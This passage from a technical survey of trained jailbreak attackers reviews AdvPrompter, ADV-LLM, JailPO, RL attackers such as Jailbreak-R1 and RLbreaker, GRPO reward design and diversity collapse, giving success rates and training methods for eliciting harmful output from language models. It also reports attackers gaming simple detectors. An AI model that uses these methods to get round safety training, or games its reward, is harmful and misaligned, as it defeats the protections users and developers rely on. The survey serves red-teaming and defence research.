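| Mistral-7B | 96.1% | 99.0% | 54.3% | 46.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 98.1% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 58.5% |
| Pythia-12B | 100% | 100% | 80.3% | 96.8% |

These numbers don't clearly show that adapting the suffix to the request helps. AdvPrompter's clearer advantage is that its readable suffixes are harder to filter out. It had little success against Llama-2-7B-Chat until Paulus and colleagues began the generator's training with suffixes found against Vicuna-13B, which raised the success rate within ten attempts to 46.1%.

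The judge used for the table only checked for refusal phrases. In one case, the suffix turned a request for help with cyberbullying into a question about recognising it, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success. Under StrongREJECT, AdvPrompter's ten-attempt score on Vicuna-7B fell from 87.5% to 72.8%, although the rival methods' scores fell by about as much.

Paulus and colleagues tested transfer by training AdvPrompter on Vicuna-13B and using its suffixes on other models. Against the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a single AdvPrompter attempt did better than the universal suffixes from GCG and AutoDAN, and the gap was wider with ten attempts. AutoDAN also ran about ten times faster, with similar or better success, when AdvPrompter supplied the candidate tokens for its search.

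Paulus and colleagues also tried training the generator with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. The generator learned to jailbreak Vicuna-7B on a single request, but its success rate didn't improve when it was trained on the full training set. They suggest this is because the generator chooses among about 32,000 tokens at every step and very few suffixes earn a high reward. Other researchers later succeeded with reinforcement learning.

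They also used AdvPrompter to harden two of its targets. They generated 2,000 attack prompts for each model and fine-tuned it on those prompts paired with refusals. AdvPrompter's success rate within six attempts on validation requests fell from 81.8% to 3.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 93.3% to 1.9% on Mistral-7B, while the models' scores on a general knowledge test dropped by at most 0.3 points. After further training against the hardened models, AdvPrompter recovered to roughly a third of its success rate against the originals.

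### When training pays for itself

Paulus and colleagues say AdvPrompter is about 800 times faster than earlier methods. It writes a suffix in 1 to 2 seconds, while a search takes 20 minutes to several hours. The ratio is about right for the shortest searches, since 20.6 minutes divided by 1.5 seconds is 824, but it excludes the time needed to train AdvPrompter.

The number of requests at which training has paid for itself is:

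break-even = training time / (search time per request − generation time per request)

Training AdvPrompter against a 7-billion-parameter target took 16 hours and 12 minutes. Once trained, it took only 1 to 2 seconds per request, while the two searches that optimise a suffix for each request averaged 20.6 and 22.9 minutes.

- Against the faster search: 972 / 20.6 ≈ 47 requests.
- Against the slower search: 972 / 22.9 ≈ 42 requests.

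The training is clearly worthwhile for someone testing a model on all of AdvBench, but not for someone with a dozen requests. The estimate is rough because the search times are averages over all six targets, two of which are larger. Training also used two GPUs, so if each search needed only one, the break-even point in GPU time would be about 85 to 94 requests.

The calculation gives different results for other pairs of methods. AmpleGCG's training data required a full search on each of 445 requests, so it can't break even on time until it has replaced at least that many new searches. At the speed Liao and Sun report for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 122 hours for 100 requests, collecting the data for that one target would take over 500 hours. A universal suffix, by contrast, took 5.6 or 6.0 hours to find in AdvPrompter's experiments and takes no extra time to reuse. AdvPrompter can never be faster overall,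 so any advantage it has over a universal suffix must be in success rate or readability.

The formula also does not account for differences in prompt quality. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG's request-by-request search succeeded on 23.7% of the training requests with one suffix each, while the basic AdvPrompter succeeded on 7.7% of the test requests with ten suffixes each. Search may therefore be better against a well-defended target, even past the break-even point.

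### Generators that produce their own training data

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities*, dropped the outside search algorithm and trained the generator on its own successful attacks. Their method, ADV-LLM, starts with a short handwritten suffix and an agreeable opening that matches how the particular target normally talks, because an untrained generator would otherwise find almost nothing that works on a well-aligned model.

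The generator then extends the starting suffix in many ways, guided by the target's token probabilities, and a refusal-phrase check picks out the successes. The generator trains on all the successes so far and samples again with less randomness, for five rounds. Attacks on weak targets often succeeded after one round, while Llama-2 and Llama-3 took more. Training took 1.5 to 2 days on eight A100 GPUs, about ten times AdvPrompter's GPU time.

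In the main results, Sun and colleagues report success rates close to 100% on every open target within 50 attempts, but they measured these on the AdvBench requests they had trained on. The results differed greatly on 100 requests from another set, MaliciousInstruct. The success rates below count only answers that a GPT-4 judge rated as detailed and useful.

| Target and attempts | AdvBench (used in training) | MaliciousInstruct (unseen) |
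|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1 attempt | 54% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 50 attempts | 94% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1 attempt | 69% | 24% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 50 attempts | 98% | 98% |

The unseen requests also differ in style, so the drop isn't purely a failure to generalise. AmpleGCG did worse on the same unseen requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, with a success rate of 2% with one attempt and 44% with 50.

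ADV-LLM transferred to closed models much better than AmpleGCG. Within 50 attempts, the version trained on Llama-3 reached 99% success on GPT-3.5 and 49% on an April 2024 version of GPT-4. The GPT-4 result depends heavily on the judge. The 49% comes from the strict judge, while Llama Guard gave 91% and checking for refusal phrases gave 100%. Since ADV-LLM filtered its own training data by checking for refusal phrases, it probably learned in part to elicit empty agreement, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that false positives got into the data.

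All these generators imitate successes and learn nothing from failures. Li, Ye and colleagues, in *JailPO*, presented at a 2025 conference, use both. They first fine-tune two models on text rewritten by GPT-3.5, one to rephrase questions and one to write reusable templates. Each model then writes ten versions of every item. The researchers send these to Llama-2-7B, count how often each gets an answer, and pair a more successful version p⁺ with a less successful one p⁻. The attacker model π learns from the pairs by minimising:

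loss = −log σ(r(p⁺) − r(p⁻) − β), where r(p) = (α / length of p) × log π(p | x)

Here x is the original question or template, r(p) is the scaled average log-probability the attacker assigns to the tokens of p, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as r increases for the better prompt relative to the worse one, and β sets the target margin between them. This is preference optimisation, a form of the preference training developers use to align models. In this setting it needs only the target's text output, not its token probabilities.

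JailPO's results are modest. With one attempt per request, its templates combined with rephrased questions succeeded on 6% of AdvBench requests to Llama-2 and 15% to GPT-3.5, while 78 templates written by people averaged 2% and 9% per attempt. So the training helped on these two harder targets, but it made almost no difference on Mistral (56%, compared with 55% for the human-written templates) or Vicuna (25%, compared with 26%). Li and colleagues also report 0% for GCG on Llama-2, far below what Liao and Sun, among others, found, which makes JailPO's comparison with search hard to trust.

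Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) trained generators on a much larger and more mechanically built collection. They combined 125 harmful requests with 912 sets of tactics taken from real jailbreaks, such as role-play and false context, to make 114,000 prompts. A formula scored each prompt on how closely it kept the original meaning and how harmful it sounded, favouring a balance between the two. The researchers fine-tuned the generators on about 24,000 high-scoring prompts. The formula doesn't use any target's response, so the generators learn to write well-disguised prompts without direct evidence that those prompts work.

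The Llama-3 version got a response without refusal phrases 84% of the time, compared with 15% to 30% for three versions of AmpleGCG. The HarmBench classifier labeled 40% of its results harmful, compared with 14% to 25% for AmpleGCG. Its mean StrongREJECT score was 0.22 out of 1. It was therefore much better than AmpleGCG at avoiding refusals but only somewhat better at getting harmful answers. The reported results for two other versions, built on different models, are identical in every row, which suggests a copying error.

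### Results on newer models

The near-perfect success rates of 2024 were mostly against Vicuna, Llama-2, the first Llama-3 and GPT-3.5, which are long out of date. The newest commercial targets in the papers on AmpleGCG-Plus, ADV-LLM and JailPO are two GPT-4o models from mid-2024, and success rates against them were already low. Kumar and colleagues made 200 attempts at each of 50 requests. On GPT-4o, AmpleGCG succeeded on 16% of requests, AmpleGCG-Plus on 18% and AdvPrompter on 4%. On the smaller GPT-4o mini, the figures were 20%, 24% and 4%. These generators had learned from older open models, so the test measures how well old attacks transfer. A generator newly trained on suffixes from a stronger model might do better.

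*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke et al., 2025) provides newer evidence for the broader idea of amortisation. Its method needs no attack training. It uses a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. The model has already learned how prompts and responses go together from its general training, so the attacker only has to fix the desired response and sample prompts that would plausibly lead to it.

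According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), this method reached 100% on three small open models with 2,000 restarts per target, and 53% on ChatGPT-5 with 100 attempts. The original analysis shows that a few samples are enough if the diffusion model accurately captures which prompts lead to a given response. The experiments used far more attempts, which suggests that the diffusion models only partly meet that condition.

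## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the generators in the previous section learn by imitation, so someone first has to find attacks for them to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), an attacker model makes its own attempts, and training changes its weights so that the rewarded ones become more likely. The attacker can learn from failures as well as successes, and it needs only the target's text output. The main weakness is that the attacker can't learn if every attempt fails.

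### Red teaming with and without reinforcement learning

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, compared RL with three simpler ways of generating attacks. They wanted opening questions that would make a chatbot reply offensively. The chatbot ran on DeepMind's Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and so did the attacker. A much smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned to recognise offensive messages, served as the judge. The four methods build on one another:

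1. Zero-shot generation: the attacker, with no examples, continued a list of questions to ask someone. This produced half a million questions.
2. Few-shot generation: the attacker's prompt also contained five of those questions, with a preference for ones that had drawn offensive replies.
3. Supervised learning: the researchers fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies.
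4. Reinforcement learning: they started from the supervised attacker and rewarded it according to how likely the judge thought it was that each reply was offensive.

In the RL runs, the researchers tried three strengths of penalty for drifting from the starting model. For comparison, they also used questions that paid human testers had written to provoke chatbots.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Unique three-word sequences |
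|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| RL, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| RL, middle penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| RL, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
| Human testers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

RL was the most effective method but reduced variety the most. With the weakest penalty, the attacker mostly repeated one kind of successful question, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" With the strongest penalty, it drew offensive replies slightly more often than the human testers did, and its questions were somewhat less varied. It also relied less on provocation, since only 13.5% of its questions were themselves offensive.

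The simpler methods compare better with RL than the headline figures suggest. Zero-shot generation found 18,444 questions that drew offensive replies, without any training. When a 7-billion-parameter attacker was shown examples drawn heavily from its most successful questions, 13.4% of its new questions drew offensive replies. This was about the same rate as the most cautious RL run, with no loss of variety. However, 36.1% of the attacker's questions were themselves offensive, which partly explains its success.

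These attacks aren't jailbreaks in the strict sense, because the chatbot followed a handwritten description of how to behave and wasn't an aligned model, and the attacker could ask about anything. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction among later attackers, between those that choose what to attack as part of the search and those that must get an answer to a specified request. Jailbreak attackers are the second kind, and their task is usually harder.

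### The training loop and its objective

Training repeats four steps, usually many thousands of times:

1. The attacker receives a harmful request x and writes a prompt p.
2. The target reads p and returns a reply z.
3. The judge compares z with x and gives a reward R(x, p, z).
4. The training algorithm shifts the attacker's weights, making p more likely if its reward was better than expected and less likely if it was worse.

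The target's weights stay fixed. The update in step 4 uses the gradient of the attacker's own probabilities, so unlike GCG, it doesn't require computing gradients through the target.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, give a typical objective. In the notation used here, training looks for the weights θ that maximise:

E[R(x, p, z)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

- E is the average over requests and over the prompts that the attacker writes for them.
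- π_θ is the attacker in training, which assigns a probability to every possible prompt.
- π_ref is a frozen copy of the attacker from before training.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the two have drifted apart. It is the average of log(π_θ(p | x) / π_ref(p | x)) over the prompts that the attacker in training writes.
- β sets the price of drifting.

Suppose that a success earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.05 (both numbers are invented). The frozen copy would write a certain prompt once in a million tries, but the trained attacker writes it once in ten. The log of the ratio is log(100,000), or about 11.5, so the penalty for this prompt is 0.05 × 11.5 ≈ 0.58, and its net value is 0.42 when it succeeds. If it succeeds only half the time, its average reward of 0.5 is less than the penalty.

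The penalty keeps the attacker writing readable text, because the frozen copy would almost never produce gibberish. It also discourages the attacker from putting all its probability on a single prompt. But a strong penalty can prevent the attacker from learning an unusual trick that works. The three RL runs by Perez and colleagues show this trade-off, which no setting of β removes.

### Scoring attempts against each other with GRPO

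Step 4 requires an estimate of how much reward to expect. If prompts for an easy request succeed nine times out of ten, another success is little evidence that the prompt was good, whereas a success on a difficult request is worth learning from. Older algorithms, such as PPO and the one that Perez and colleagues used, usually train an additional network to predict the reward. GRPO instead has the attacker write several prompts for the same request and uses their average reward as the estimate.

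Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, use the standard formula. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

The constant ε only prevents division by zero. The update sums Aᵢ · ∇log π_θ(pᵢ | x) over the group, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the attacker's weights. A positive advantage raises the probability of a prompt, and a negative one lowers it. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the attacker.

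Suppose the attacker writes eight prompts that ask the model from the earlier sections about plum cake. Two get a recipe and score 1, and the other six score 0.

- Mean reward: 2 / 8 = 0.25.
- Standard deviation: √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43.
- Advantage of each success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73.
- Advantage of each failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The two successes together weigh as much as the six failures (2 × 1.73 = 6 × 0.58, apart from rounding). If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so GRPO gives a rarer success more weight.

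If all eight attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in this case, so the group has no effect on the weights. The same happens if all eight succeed. Either way, the attacker uses eight queries and learns nothing from them about attacking the target.

### Why robust targets are hard to learn against

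Stronger targets produce more of these useless groups. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, a group of eight contains both a success and a failure with probability 1 − (1 − s)⁸ − s⁸.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight that teach something | Attempts needed per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | 8 |
| 10% | 57.0% | 14 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | about 1,000 |

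Learning to attack a target that resists 99.9% of attempts therefore takes more than a hundred times as many attempts as learning to attack one that resists half of them. *Learning on the Job* (2025), which is about training on ordinary tasks, reaches a similar conclusion from the size of the gradient. The signal is strongest on questions that the model gets right half the time. If s is the model's success rate on a question, the average size of the advantages in a large group is 2√(s(1 − s)), which peaks at s = 50%.

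The few useful groups are also noisy. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when successes are rare, the algorithm often has to estimate what success looks like from a single example. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if the one successful plum cake prompt happened to mention a thunderstorm, the update makes thunderstorms more likely along with whatever worked. The algorithm can separate the two only after further successes that don't mention thunderstorms.

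Sparse rewards can also stall reinforcement learning on tasks unrelated to attacks. *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to answer questions, giving the task reward only for an exact match with the correct answer. That reward stayed at zero for several hundred steps. The model still earned a small reward for correct formatting, so a total score above zero hid the fact that it wasn't learning the task. With partial credit for overlapping words, the task reward was already 0.23 at the fifth step.

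Partial credit is an obvious remedy for jailbreak attackers too, and graded judges such as StrongREJECT can provide it. Bullwinkel and colleagues add a separate score for whether the attacker's prompt is coherent and still about the original request. The attacker can improve on that score while every attack fails, so it may learn to write convincing attacks that don't work.

Another remedy is to start RL with a better attacker. Perez and colleagues started from their supervised model, and Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned their attacker on 2,000 examples adapted from existing jailbreaks. When Guo and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the average success rate dropped from 65.2% to 55.9%, and the attacks were less varied.

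Researchers can also begin with an easier target. Guo and colleagues weakened a target's safety training to three different degrees and trained the attacker against the weakest copy first. When they trained against the original from the start, the reward never rose steadily. They had chosen GRPO partly to cope with rare rewards, but it can't help when every attempt in a group fails, and this experiment suggests that much of the improvement came from the easier targets. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), which trains attackers for prompt injection, similarly argues that encouraging exploration doesn't guarantee a first success within a limited number of queries, but practice on an easier target can produce an attacker that occasionally succeeds on the next one.

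Finally, the algorithm can give rare successes more weight than GRPO does. *PISmith* (2026), also about prompt injection, argues that a success is more informative than a failure because it reveals a weakness, while a failure shows only that one wording didn't work. It increases the advantage of successes when they are rare and returns to ordinary GRPO as they become common. This helps the attacker learn more from its first success but doesn't help it find that success.

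### Writing the whole prompt or choosing the next edit

Jailbreak-R1, the attacker that Guo and colleagues trained, writes the whole prompt. RLbreaker, the attack in *When LLM Meets DRL* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024), instead keeps a collection of prompt templates and improves them by editing. Its RL-trained part only chooses which of five edits to make next, such as shortening or rephrasing, and another language model makes the edit.

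| | Jailbreak-R1 | RLbreaker |
|---|---|---|
| What RL trains | A language model with 7 billion parameters | A small classifier |
| What it chooses at each step | The next token | One of five edits |
| What writes the prompt | The trained model | A separate language model |
| Reward for an attack | A judge's yes or no, plus a bonus for variety | Similarity to a reference answer |
| What happens at attack time | The model writes a complete prompt | The classifier guides a new search |

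Chen and colleagues chose a small set of actions because an attacker that picks from a whole vocabulary has far too many possibilities to explore. They tested this by replacing the five edits with individual tokens, and the success rate fell to zero. Writing whole prompts may still work with a different starting point. Jailbreak-R1 also picks tokens, but it starts from a language model that already wrote fluent text and was then trained on jailbreaks, so it doesn't have to discover sentences by trial and error.

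RLbreaker did much better than GPTFuzzer, a search attack that uses similar edits but picks them at random. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLbreaker succeeded on 52.5% of test questions to Llama-2-70B-Chat, compared with 15.0% for GPTFuzzer. The figures were 36.9% and 10.3% on GPT-3.5, and 100% and 56.9% on the open model Mixtral-8x7B. A version of RLbreaker that chose its edits at random also did notably worse than the trained one, so the learned choices seem to matter.

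The exact figures warrant caution for two reasons. First, RLbreaker tries one template after another until GPT-4 accepts a reply, and the reported success rate also relies on GPT-4's judgment, so any reply that GPT-4 wrongly accepts counts as a success. Second, the reward is a questionable measure of success. It measures how closely the target's reply resembles an unaligned model's answer to the same question. On Mixtral, replies to GPTFuzzer's prompts were closer to those reference answers than replies to RLbreaker's, although GPT-4 counted far fewer of them as successes.

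The classifier's training transfers only partly to other models. After training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, RLbreaker succeeded on 75.0% of questions to Vicuna-7B, but after training on Vicuna it succeeded on only 20.0% of questions to Llama-2. Chen and colleagues argue that a better-defended model forces the attacker to learn more sophisticated tactics, which then work on weaker models. Choosing a training target therefore involves a tradeoff, because the attacker learns the most from models on which it rarely earns a reward.

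In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) tested which of RLbreaker's design choices mattered. Doubling the number of available edits from five to ten made the attacker worse on the targets they tried, even though it could still use the original five. Training on 20 questions worked better than training on 5 or on all 520 in AdvBench. They then compared a graded reward, the similarity itself, with a yes-or-no reward for passing a similarity threshold.

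| Target | No attack | Yes-or-no reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that the graded reward helps on targets that refuse more often, where a yes-or-no reward is nearly always zero. Consistent with this explanation, the graded reward did better in every combination when they put safety filters around the targets. But Qwen refused about as many of the bare requests as the smaller Llama model did, and the yes-or-no reward was clearly better on Qwen. The differences on the Llama models are also small enough to be due to chance. A graded reward probably helps an attacker get started, but once successes are common it can steer the attacker towards replies that merely resemble an answer. All four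 targets are small, and the study measures success partly by the same similarity score it uses as a reward.

Jailbreak-R1 avoids the edit-and-query search. In its own paper's evaluation, its average success rate over eight targets was 65.2%, compared with 52.3% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best competing method. Its success rate was 36.0% on Claude 3.5 and 89.5% on Vicuna-7B. Extra training against Llama-2-7B-Chat raised its success on that model by 3.8% but lowered it by 4.3% on Llama-3-8B, so some of what it learned was specific to one target. Guo and colleagues concede that safety classifiers can easily detect its prompts.

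Those targets are now old, but trained attackers can still jailbreak newer models. Song and colleagues trained an attacker only against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it succeeded on 71.0% of AdvBench requests to Claude Opus 4.6 within ten attempts. The attacker spreads each attack over several messages, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Jailbreak-R1's.

RL teaches attacker models how to attack, as well as making some of them more willing to do so. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this using models whose makers had removed their safety training. These uncensored models were willing to write attacks but did it badly. With one message per attack, an uncensored version of Qwen2.5-14B succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 22.5% of AdvBench requests. The ordinary version succeeded on about 23% before RL and 79.1% after it. Willingness does matter for some models. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before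 it answers, started at zero because it recognised the task and held back, and RL raised its success rate to 79.1% as well.

### Training for goals the attacker hasn't seen

An attacker may succeed on new requests because it has learned a general skill, or because it has learned tricks that suit the kinds of request in its training. With AdvBench, testing on held-out requests from the same dataset doesn't distinguish these explanations very well, because most of the requests are similar. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) addressed the problem by holding out entire goals from training.

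The team, from the chip company NVIDIA, started with Qwen3-8B with its safety training intact. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for weaknesses. Most of the 15 training goals involved offensive text, such as insults, threats, slurs and sexual content, but a few involved other things, such as product keys for Windows 10. Most of the held-out goals involved code. They included malware, an exploit that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's server, raw control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal, and programs that rely on software packages that don't exist. Such programs are dangerous because a criminal could publish a malicious package under the invented name.

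The attacker receives a goal in plain language. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, first expands each goal into specific examples and ways to disguise the request. Combining these gave about 36,000 different training inputs. Qwen3-235B also writes a rubric of five yes-or-no questions for judging whether a reply achieves the goal, which avoids the need for a specialised judge for every goal.

Training uses GRPO with three levels of reward:

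- The lowest is for output so badly formatted that no attack can be extracted from it.
- A slightly higher one is for a properly formatted attack that fails.
- A much higher one is for an attack that succeeds according to the rubric.

Because there is a middle reward level, a group can have unequal rewards even when every attack fails. Those differences teach the attacker to follow the format, but not how to attack better. The inputs were detailed enough that the untrained model already succeeded fairly often.

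The researchers trained attackers against three targets and tested them on two, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They selected the attacker that did best on a separate set of inputs for the training goals. This attacker, trained against Gemma, succeeded 85% of the time on the training goals, compared with 33.89% for the untrained model, and 29.35% of the time on the held-out goals, compared with 20.87%. Another attacker, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8% on the held-out goals.

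The attacker learned some skill that applies to new goals, but it improved much more on its training goals, by about 51 percentage points compared with 8 to 17 on held-out goals. The untrained model received the same examples and disguises for each held-out goal, so the larger model's help doesn't explain the trained attacker's advantage there. The results of longer training also suggest that the attacker was memorizing attacks for its training goals. Three passes through the data gave the best results on those goals, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier, which the researchers interpreted as possible overfitting.

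However, the two gains were measured differently. On the training goals, the researchers used the same rubrics that had supplied the reward, though with a larger model as judge, so an attack that exploited a badly written rubric would still count as a success. On the held-out goals, they used garak's detectors, which are mostly simple programs that look for patterns in the text and which the attacker had never trained on.

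These detectors have problems of their own, which show up in the results for individual goals:

- On some held-out goals, both the trained and untrained models scored zero. The process that wrote the inputs had changed the goal, so the attacker was pursuing something that the detector didn't check. In a test of leaking personal data through an image link, for example, the inputs didn't make clear that the reply had to contain an image.
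- For malware, the detector only checked whether the reply contained code. It missed some programs, including many in Python, but it also counted replies in which the target refused the exact request and supplied code for something related or for part of the task. It usually takes a security expert to tell how dangerous such code is.
- Inventing a software package is a mistake, and a target can make it without complying with anything it would normally refuse. Success on those goals therefore says little about getting past safety training.

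The held-out average is therefore a rough measure of jailbreaking skill. A better test would hold out goals that the target reliably refuses and have human experts judge the replies. Padmakumar and colleagues would also have preferred human judges, but the code-related goals require specialist knowledge.

The study does give a reason to train on many goals at once. Its earlier experiments trained attackers on one goal at a time, with a garak detector as the reward. Some learned to copy the example in their instructions. The malware attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security script, which satisfied a detector that looked only for code. With many goals and generated rubrics, the attacks became more elaborate, and the researchers found no significant reward hacking.

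The best trained models' successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's, but among the trained models, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks. The researchers then added a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set. In one configuration, this slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised both variety and success on the held-out goals. In the configuration that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the attacker became almost useless, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. They had enough computing power for only one run of each configuration, so the collapse, like the gap between 29.35% and 37.8%, could be partly due to chance.

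## Why trained attackers repeat themselves

An attacker rewarded only for success has no incentive to move on from the first attack that works. Suppose that, against the model that refuses to discuss baking, a prompt about a school play succeeds 60% of the time and one disguised as a shopping list succeeds 50% of the time (invented numbers). An attacker that alternates between them earns an average reward of 0.55 per attempt, while one that always uses the play earns 0.60. Training therefore favours the play until the attacker stops producing the shopping list. If the two prompts worked equally well, using both would still earn no extra reward, and early luck with one could lead training to eliminate the other. Researchers call this narrowing diversity collapse or mode collapse.

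The collapse may not matter to a criminal, who needs only one attack that works. But a red team needs to find as many different weaknesses as it can, and ten thousand versions of the school play reveal only one. Weaknesses also differ between models. Song and colleagues labelled successful jailbreaks of three commercial models using a list of 397 fine-grained strategies. Fictional settings worked most often on GPT-5-mini, while requests for step-by-step instructions were among the most common successes on Claude Opus 4.6. On each model, the ten most common strategies made up only about half of the total. An attacker that used only fictional settings could therefore make Claude look safer than it is.

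### How much diversity training removes

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the collapse in an attacker trained with GRPO, with success as its only reward. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, and it trained in turn with a defender, Phi-4-mini, which learned to refuse its attacks. After each update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 AdvBench requests outside its training set. Tava turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculated attack diversity retention (ADR):

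ADR = Σ_b d_b(trained) / Σ_b d_b(untrained)

Here d_b is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of the prompts written for request b. An ADR of 1 means the attacker's prompts are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means they have lost a quarter of that spread.

| Run | ADR after 12 rounds | ADR adjusted for length | First-attempt success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 4%, 85% |
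| 2 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0%, 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0%, 77% |

The success rates are against the original defender, so they reflect only what the attacker learned. The adjustment for length matters because prompts grew longer during training, and longer prompts tended to have closer embeddings even before training. After this adjustment, diversity still falls by roughly 30%, but the uncertainty intervals extend above 0.75. Tava also decided to stop training after seeing that diversity had fallen below 0.75 in all three runs, which makes the final figures look more certain than they are.

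Diversity rose before it declined in two runs, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level. In one of them, it stayed above the starting level for eight updates. A short experiment could therefore end before the collapse.

The kinds of attack changed too. Prompts that present the request as fiction or a thought experiment rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. But in the third run, successes stayed spread over four strategies, and ADR still fell as far as in the other runs. An attacker can evidently keep several strategies while becoming more repetitive within each.

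### Where the narrowing starts

The attacker may repeat itself because the defender learns to refuse more attacks, leaving fewer that work. A follow-up study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), tested this by repeating the training with a defender that never changed. Another run kept the changing defender but halved the attacker's learning rate, which sets the size of its updates.

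| Version | ADR after 12 updates | ADR after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Defender trained too | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Defender trained, half the attacker's learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacker's prompts became less varied sooner when the defender was frozen, so the collapse didn't require a changing defender, and changes in the defender delayed it. Smaller updates delayed it further, partly because the attacker also learned more slowly.

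Tava traces the repetition to what happens between the judge's verdict and the attacker's next update. From the first update, successful prompts were more alike than the attacker's prompts as a whole. A new prompt was also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous round had succeeded. Training only on successes therefore narrows the range of prompts the attacker writes, and the next round starts from that narrower range.

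The arithmetic of GRPO helps explain why the alternatives disappear even when they work. Late in the run with a trained defender, more than 80% of the attacker's prompts opened with the same four words. Those prompts succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. In a typical group of 16 prompts, 14 would have the common opening:

- Mean success of the group: (14 × 0.62 + 2 × 0.52) / 16 = 0.6075.
- Standard deviation: √(0.6075 × 0.3925) ≈ 0.488.
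- Average advantage with the common opening: (0.62 − 0.6075) / 0.488 ≈ +0.03.
- Average advantage without it: (0.52 − 0.6075) / 0.488 ≈ −0.18.

Tava measured average advantages close to these. A red team would value finding an attack that works half the time, but here training makes that attack rarer because the group's average is higher.

This explanation fits the records, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Each version had only one run, and the runs with the frozen and trained defenders had already diverged by 0.16 in ADR after two updates, before their setups differed. Tava didn't test whether changing the reward would stop the collapse. The advantage of prompts that resemble earlier successes could also come from the judge's preferences, in which case the attacker is partly converging on the judge's mistakes.

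### Paying for novelty

The simplest remedy is to pay the attacker for trying something new. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added two kinds of bonus to the usual objective, which becomes the average of:

R − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) − λ_E · log π_θ(p | x) + λ₁ · B_words(p) + λ₂ · B_meaning(p)

- R is the reward for the target's reply, and the KL term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.
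- −log π_θ(p | x) is the entropy bonus, which is large when the attacker writes a prompt p that it was unlikely to write.
- B_words(p) = −Σₙ SelfBLEU(p, n), where SelfBLEU measures how many n-word sequences p shares with all earlier prompts.
- B_meaning(p) = −Σ cos(φ(p), φ(p′)), where φ is an embedding and the sum runs over all earlier prompts p′.
- The λs set the weight of each bonus.

The entropy bonus alone made little difference. It rewards randomness, but an attacker can choose at random among a few familiar prompts. The novelty bonuses depend on a record of earlier attempts, so the bonus for a prompt shrinks each time the attacker repeats it.

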